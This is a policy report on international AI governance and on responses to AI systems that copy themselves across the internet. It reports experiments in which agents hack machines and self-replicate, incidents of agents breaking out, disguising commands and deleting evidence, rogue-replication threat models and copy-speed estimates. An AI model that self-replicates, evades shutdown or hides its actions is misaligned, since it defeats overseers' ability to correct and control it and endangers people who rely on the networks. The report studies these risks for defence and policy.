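Once inspectors have located a data centre, they still need to determine whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the options for verification and concluded that most needed years of development.

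The most practical idea is to slow the links between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange updates, and a full set of updates for a one-terabyte model can also be about a terabyte. While serving customers, the chips send out far less data, since written answers for a thousand customers total well under a megabyte a second. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. The group could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not need to see anyone's code. The weakness of this approach is that AI companies keep publishing training methods that need less communication.

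Inspectors could also ask the operator for a log of every job, run some of the jobs again and compare the results. The log would have to be nearly complete, because in 30 days 10,000 H100s could carry out more than 25 training runs of 10^24 operations. Operators would have to account for over 96 per cent of the chips' time to rule out even one such run. The inspectors would also need a data centre that both governments trust, where they could repeat the jobs without leaking military or commercial secrets.

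A more ambitious approach is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor would record what is in the chip's memory and check it against the declared job. If anyone tried to open the casing, it would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite a separate estimate of two to five years for chip security that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state.

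| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, seals, sales records, satellites | Available now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors on chips | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| Proof that nobody has kept a copy of a deleted model | No known method |

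If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work with today's technology, but companies would lose the income from those chips. A treaty would therefore cost much more if it were signed before inspectors had better ways to check how chips are used.

### How many inspectors it would take

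The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors over 700 facilities. It uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. This work costs roughly €150 million a year and employs somewhat under 900 people, fewer than 300 of them inspectors.

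The draft gives no figures for staff or cost, so this is a rough estimate. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night all year takes about five people. If the chips ended up in 300 sites, and the United States and China each kept one inspector on duty at every site, they would need 3,000 inspectors between them, more than ten times as many as the IAEA has. At €200,000 each, the inspectors would cost €600 million a year, about a tenth of what Huawei spent on its Horinger data centre. Governments could easily afford that. Recruiting 3,000 people who could recognise a disguised training run would be much harder, because AI companies want the same people and pay them well.

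Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task in one respect. They can measure whether uranium has been removed from a store, whereas a chip used for forbidden training looks the same afterwards. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists verification among eight ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In his paper, Barnett describes 15 developments that could make such an agreement impossible by the time governments want it. He classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse.

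| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Existing chips spread too widely to find; too many factories make new ones | People learn to defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need less training compute | Training works across many small sites; bans on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases or steals one; an AI system that can survive without people gets out | | |
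| Politics | | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not punish violators |

Barnett worries about algorithms because improving them lets developers do more within a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold each year, the lowest estimate he collects, it falls 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) in three years. A fixed limit of 10^24 operations would then allow models that would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. At 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, the three-year factor would be 216,000.

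The 16 chips that anyone may own without monitoring would need two years to do 10^24 operations. After three years of 3-fold annual progress, they could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today in 27 days. If annual progress were 60-fold, they would need only five minutes and a single H100 would need 78 minutes, so inspectors would have to worry about individual computers.

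The highest estimate is probably far too pessimistic once the agreement is in force, because its research bans are meant to slow this progress. But even at the lowest estimate, the margin would disappear quickly. After one year of 3-fold progress, 10^24 operations would be enough to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier three months before the draft appeared. A government that signed in 2027 would therefore need lower limits than those in the draft. The Council can change the limits, but only if both the United States and China agree.

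The rankings are Barnett's judgement, and he works for the organisation that wrote the draft. But they fit the history of encryption, where the American government could loosen or tighten its licensing rules but could not make people forget public-key cryptography. Barnett also warns that governments may not notice when they pass a point of no return, because nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

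He recommends cheap steps that would keep a halt possible, including keeping track of chips and persuading small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. He would also keep chipmaking machines in countries likely to accept inspections. A government that never wanted a halt could still use most of these measures to catch smugglers.

### What happens to violators and non-members

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

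The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, even one that has not joined the treaty. These could include hacking the project, seizing the chips or bombing the data centre. The attacker would not need prior permission, but it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The Council would review the action afterwards, and members would promise not to retaliate.

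A non-member would not have made such a promise, and might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues justify these attacks under the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is one.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. North Korea, a much weaker country than the United States or China, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres. If Chinese officials distrust Nvidia chips that might reveal their location, they are unlikely to accept American switches.

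### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can restrain each other without a long negotiation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now at Meta. They doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armies want the AI abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

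They instead expect fear of sabotage to deter governments from building superintelligence. If one country got close, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

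The attacks would become more severe if milder ones failed. Spies would first read the developer's messages. Hackers could then secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult because a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

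Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that this could turn into a wider war. They want governments to agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

These precautions would help, but a government would still have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's AI project had become intolerable, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps to disguise sabotage. But this also weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault does not learn that its rival is serious, and a government with a real software fault may think it is under attack.

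AI agents add to the confusion, because Chinese officials who found an American company's agents inside one of their data centres might reasonably suspect the American government. Destroying a data centre would not remove copies of the weights stored elsewhere. An American missile strike on a site in Inner Mongolia would also be an attack by one nuclear power on another, even if the two governments had agreed to call it something else.

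The draft treaty also relies on the threat of force, but it would make a mistaken attack less likely by defining a violation with published numbers and requiring talks before an attack except in an emergency. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to be temporary and think fear of sabotage would encourage states to accept verification. If so, deterrence might lead to a treaty, though it might also cause a crisis before one is negotiated.

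### The cost to liberty

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Civilisation might then have survived only with near-total surveillance and a world authority able to act on it. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that he treats this as one consideration to weigh against others and also discusses the dangers of surveillance. The essayist largely accepts the correction but still disputes Bostrom's argument.

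MIRI's researchers say that governments can avoid Bostrom's choice on AI by acting early. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the MIRI-linked book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban today need not intrude on the average person any more than nuclear controls do. But if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do serious AI research on a laptop in ten years, and governments would then have to monitor laptops or give up on enforcing the ban.

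Most people would notice little at first, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s and existing chatbots would keep working. But the limit could fall. Scher and colleagues consider a limit of eight, the number that *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review, attributes to the book. People would also miss out on any benefits that better general-purpose models might have brought, including medical discoveries.

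The treaty would place a severe burden on researchers. Governments would track their jobs, question them and punish them for publishing restricted research. If delay seemed dangerous, the head of the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research immediately, and the change would stand for 30 days without the Council's approval. An unelected official could therefore make an engineer's lawful project a crime.

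Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for liberty, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious argument, but only for people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting real restrictions to prevent a dictatorship they don't expect any time soon.

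Adam Thierer argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that global control of AI is unwise and unlikely to work. He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He expects many countries to refuse a ban while their adversaries keep developing AI, and he thinks enforcing one could create a danger as grave as war. He accepts treaties against some malicious uses, but otherwise prefers constant contact between governments and developers, along with professional standards and other informal rules.

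The provisions on bombing data centres partly support Thierer's warning about war. His alternative has not worked well either. OpenAI had its own safety policy in July 2026 and still restarted the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather make society harder to damage than try to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they called resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks, and they developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute published both.

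Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The draft treaty does the first two. They write that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, because the basic techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. A policy that depends on a single barrier could also fail suddenly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

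Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people have been freely available for years, but defenders used them too and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for similar testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

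The paper dismisses chips as a bottleneck for training too quickly, since a treaty would apply to both the American and Chinese supply. Its argument about models whose weights are already public is stronger.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. The slow cleanup of Conficker supports this concern. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the American government is good at this kind of work, which needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies.

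Resilience would still help against loss of control, although their essay is mostly about misuse. An AI system trying to copy itself could break into fewer computers if owners had fixed their security flaws. Backup plans for essential services would help against slow drift, which the draft treaty does not address because it would let companies and public agencies keep handing work to the models they already have. Governments could start on both kinds of preparation without China's agreement.

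## Plans for shutting down AI that has spread across the internet

If prevention fails, governments may have to stop AI systems that are copying themselves from computer to computer, with no operator they can contact. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the computing professor Vishal Misra, who, like Heidy Khlaaf, blames the summer's incidents on training and lax security. Misra may be right about the cause, but the copies would be just as hard to remove whether the system was pursuing a badly chosen task or had plans of its own.

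### What the replication experiments found

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in late 2024 that two freely available models could start running copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The models already had access to the machines and did not have to break in. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, setting up the copy and keeping it running. The five frontier models they tested could do many of the steps but posed no credible threat of completing the whole sequence.

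In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who work with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told agents to break into another machine and install a working copy of a model on it. Excluding trials in which a model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the version from May 2025. An open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The commercial models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. In a separate demonstration, the small model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction.

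These targets were deliberately weak, each with one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. In the main experiments, success also became rarer with each successive machine. A larger open-weight model succeeded in 19 per cent of trials on the first machine, while its copies succeeded in 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. However, a real system could keep trying and would need only some of its attempts to work.

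In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a team led from the University of Toronto tested an AI-driven worm on a more varied network. They released it on 33 isolated machines for a week and repeated this 15 times. On average, it spread to 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent. A few software fixes can stop an ordinary worm, because it carries a fixed set of attacks. This one planned a separate attack for each machine and ran its model on the chips it captured. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model was trained, because it could read the published warnings.

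The Toronto researchers had planted common security flaws in the network and written the software that guided the model, which would probably have done worse without this help. But they also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and a criminal would have no reason to leave those out.

Both teams relied on machines with powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether copies could run on cheap home devices instead. They think small models may be able to do this within months, with the number of copies doubling every few days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, has completed the test by itself so far. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, and it was installing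 a much smaller model on eight simulated devices. When the researchers ran a mid-sized model across 15 real television boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

An expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. The measurements support a narrower claim than the headlines, because all the models that could spread by themselves were too big for home devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

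The weakness of the targets is also less reassuring than it was in May, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's servers in July. OpenAI and Anthropic have also relaxed their policies on replication. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer treats the ability to replicate as grounds for holding back a release, and that Anthropic has removed it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

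### Breaking out and full escape

Oliver Sourbut, one of the researchers behind RepliBench, distinguishes between breaking out and full escape. An agent breaks out when it gets past the barriers around it but still runs on its operator's chips. In a full escape, it runs on machines the operator cannot switch off, and it can keep itself running there.

The July attack was a breakout. Fortune (2026) describes another serious case, which the AI Security Institute found in its own tests. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then deleted the evidence.

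Nobody had confirmed a full escape by early December 2026. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK, the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. The lack of a confirmed escape is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal.

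### What the copies would need

An escaped system would need chips, electricity and network connections, which it would have to pay for or steal. One copy of a one-terabyte model needs 16 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. The copy would have to earn that much or take over chips without their owners noticing.

Home devices are cheap and hardly anyone watches them, which is how the Kimwolf botnet reached 1.8 million of them. But they are too weak to run a very capable model at a useful speed. As long as that remains true, the most dangerous copies should also be the easiest to find, because they need more powerful computers, which are watched more closely. Better small models would make it easier for dangerous copies to hide on home devices.

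In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes imagined AI agents that made money, for example through online scams, and used it to obtain more chips, which they spread over many small sites that the authorities would struggle to find. The three researchers saw no decisive barrier to a large population of these agents, but they disagreed about whether such a population was likely to arise. One good reason to doubt it is that the agents would be competing for chips with every legitimate company and criminal gang that wanted them, and most companies would not have the added expense of hiding.

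### The speed of copying and the speed of government

Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If every copy immediately made another, ten rounds of copying would take about 22 hours and produce 1,024 copies.

The copies would run short of chips first, because 1,024 of them would need 16,384 H100s. A smaller model has fewer such problems. The model Palisade sent through three machines has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At two bytes per parameter, it would take seven minutes to copy over the same connection. The whole chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per machine, so breaking in and setting up the copy probably took longer than sending the file.

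Governments have rarely acted this fast. In June, Anthropic took almost five hours to switch off two models after receiving the Commerce Department's letter, enough time for two rounds of copying. That was an easy case because it involved one willing company and there were no copies to find. The defenders against the Conficker worm were already organised, and they had weeks rather than hours to persuade foreign registries to help.

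Slower growth would still be difficult to reverse. If the copies doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in 60 days, provided there were enough vulnerable machines. If police then removed 99 per cent of them at once, the population would recover in 20 days. To stop it growing, they would have to remove about 21 per cent of the copies every day. By comparison, infections with the Conficker worm fell by 37 per cent a year.

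### Detecting an escape from public signals

The authorities would first have to notice that a system had escaped, and its developer might not know or might not tell them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect uncontrolled AI from public information. It draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as computer security and open-source intelligence, and lists 12 kinds of trace. Some are easy to collect, such as conversations that users publish after an AI system has behaved strangely. Others include leaked login keys and signs that a system is far more thorough than its task requires.

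The most direct sign of an escape would be a system connecting to unexpected computers or copying itself across them. Bollinger and colleagues rate this sign very valuable but hard to detect from outside, unless a regulator can get data from the companies that own the computers. They have more confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, since an agent that uses a model hosted by one of these companies has to contact it at every step. This could expose many misbehaving agents, but it would be much less useful against a system running its own weights on stolen chips, which wouldn't need to contact a provider.

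The team accepts that a loss of control cannot be detected from public sources in real time or with high confidence, and it had no confirmed case on which to test its methods. It recommends an international monitoring body that does not depend on AI companies for money, and arrangements for cloud companies to share data. Sharing this data would probably help more than the public sources, but it would reduce ordinary customers' privacy.

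### Three emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a paper from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and without other countries' help.

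The least destructive plan is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", which would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would find the rogue system and delete it. The defenders' programs could use entire data centres, while the rogue system might have only the chips it could steal. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but it is highly speculative. A hunter that people could reliably control might be too restricted to defeat the rogue system, while a less restricted one might itself escape control. Digital vermin would also slow down the computers of the people they were meant to protect.

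Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the system from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and they would have to act almost simultaneously.
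- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system, could switch them off. Nine of the twelve operators are based in the United States, and the rest are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most domain names would stop working after about a day, but a capable AI system could store the numerical addresses it needed and manage without names.
- Engineers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the rest would find other routes.

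None of these measures would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Hospitals, banks and water companies would also lose access to it. Ortutay recalls that a security company's faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, although the internet itself kept working.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

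Nobody can be sure what an electromagnetic pulse attack would destroy. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large data centres may be fairly well shielded, so many of the chips could survive while the power grid failed. Copies of the AI stored on disk could be run again once power returned, but patients on ventilators could die before then. To other nuclear powers, the attack would look exactly like a first strike, and they might respond to it as one. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, which understates the problem.

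Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, though he says they would probably be better whenever officials know where the copies are. These measures need the cooperation of whoever controls the site, so he wants governments to make joint plans before a crisis. He considers prevention most important because none of the three emergency options is reliable.

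### Containing the system before restoring services

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more general response plan. It separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones. An accidental case could begin with many AI systems reacting to each other faster than anyone can follow, as automated traders do in a sudden market crash.

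For accidental cases, he recommends circuit breakers that disconnect the systems automatically and let operators restart them after a check. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have equivalents. Against an adversary, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each approved by a higher level of government, and keep them all in force until they had confirmed that the danger was over. There are three classes of response.

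| Class | Against an adversarial system | In an accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off-switches, points at which a person must approve the next step |
| 1: serious restrictions | Shutting down networks and computing clusters, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
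| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting off power and industrial production, despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

As a rule of thumb, officials should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause.

Gruetzemacher then divides the work into containment, neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the system from operating freely, for example by disconnecting the networks it uses. Neutralisation removes the remaining threat, and it has to come before officials restore normal services because surviving copies would otherwise spread again over the reopened networks. He imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when restrictions ease.

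If copies doubled every three days, a single missed copy would become more than 1,000 a month after the networks reopened. Officials might therefore have to keep businesses offline while they searched for remaining copies, even if there were none, and public pressure to reconnect would grow every day. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" until the checks are complete. Replacing all the affected hardware would be safer, but he doubts that any government would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

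The framework depends on officials knowing which kind of case they face, and Gruetzemacher leaves the problem of telling them apart for later work. This could be difficult even with good evidence. OpenAI's agents in July were trying to pass a test, which sounds accidental, but some of them also disguised their commands. If officials treated an adversarial AI as an accidental case, a quick restart would set it free again.

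He also counts gradual dependence on AI among the accidental cases. Circuit breakers are poorly suited to this case because disconnecting a system does not bring back the staff it replaced.

### Who could give the order

In the United States, the relevant legal powers are scattered and mostly meant for other purposes. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming that there is war or a threat of war. An AI system with no country behind it might not qualify. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies but not to private companies. The energy secretary can give orders to protect the electricity grid after the president declares a grid emergency, though Congress intended this power to keep the grid working. A judge can authorise the FBI to delete a program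 from private computers, as in the botnet cases, but a warrant is poorly suited to a program that keeps moving to new computers. The shutdown powers Congress is now considering would apply to developers, who may have no access to the escaped copies.

Some other governments have broader powers. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the disruption of communications. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven. China can restrict communications across a whole region. It cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after the riots of July 2009. The Xinjiang shutdown is a good reason to put strict time limits on any new power to disconnect people, and to let a court or legislature end its use.

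No one has general authority to order shutdowns across borders. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, lets a member suspend its own international connections if it notifies the others immediately. A government can therefore isolate its own country, but it cannot order a data centre abroad to close. It could ask through police channels, as in the botnet takedowns, or break into the foreign machines and risk looking like an attacker. Gruetzemacher accepts that no single country could manage a widely spread system without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be an obvious place to make shutdown requests, if the two governments agreed in advance on how to check them and how quickly to act.

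### What exercises have shown and what preparation might cost

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in the spring of 2025. In all, 50 participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and had spread worldwide.

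The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had carried out the attack, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first few days could ruin the response. The players found some steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered and strengthening the defences of essential services.

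Participants also thought that the government was poorly equipped to shut down particular machines, would need help from the companies that made and ran them, and had no detailed plan. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and each session lasted two hours, so the exercise is better evidence of what is missing than of how a real government would behave. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, also calls for comprehensive emergency procedures.

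These plans do not include costs, so the figures here are rough estimates. Keeping 20 specialists on duty day and night takes about 100 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, and another $30 million might pay for equipment and regular exercises with cloud companies and foreign governments. The American economy produces roughly $85 billion of goods and services a day. If an internet shutdown reduced that by a tenth, ending the shutdown ten minutes sooner would save about as much as the team costs in a year.

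Backups for essential services would cost far more. They include reserves of food and medicine, spare equipment for the power grid and ways to run hospitals without a network. But they would also help in a war, a storm or a ransomware attack, so only part of their cost should be attributed to AI. Gruetzemacher argues that such backups would make leaders more willing to act. A president who knew that hospitals could manage for two weeks without the internet could order a shutdown much sooner than one who had to guess how long they could manage.
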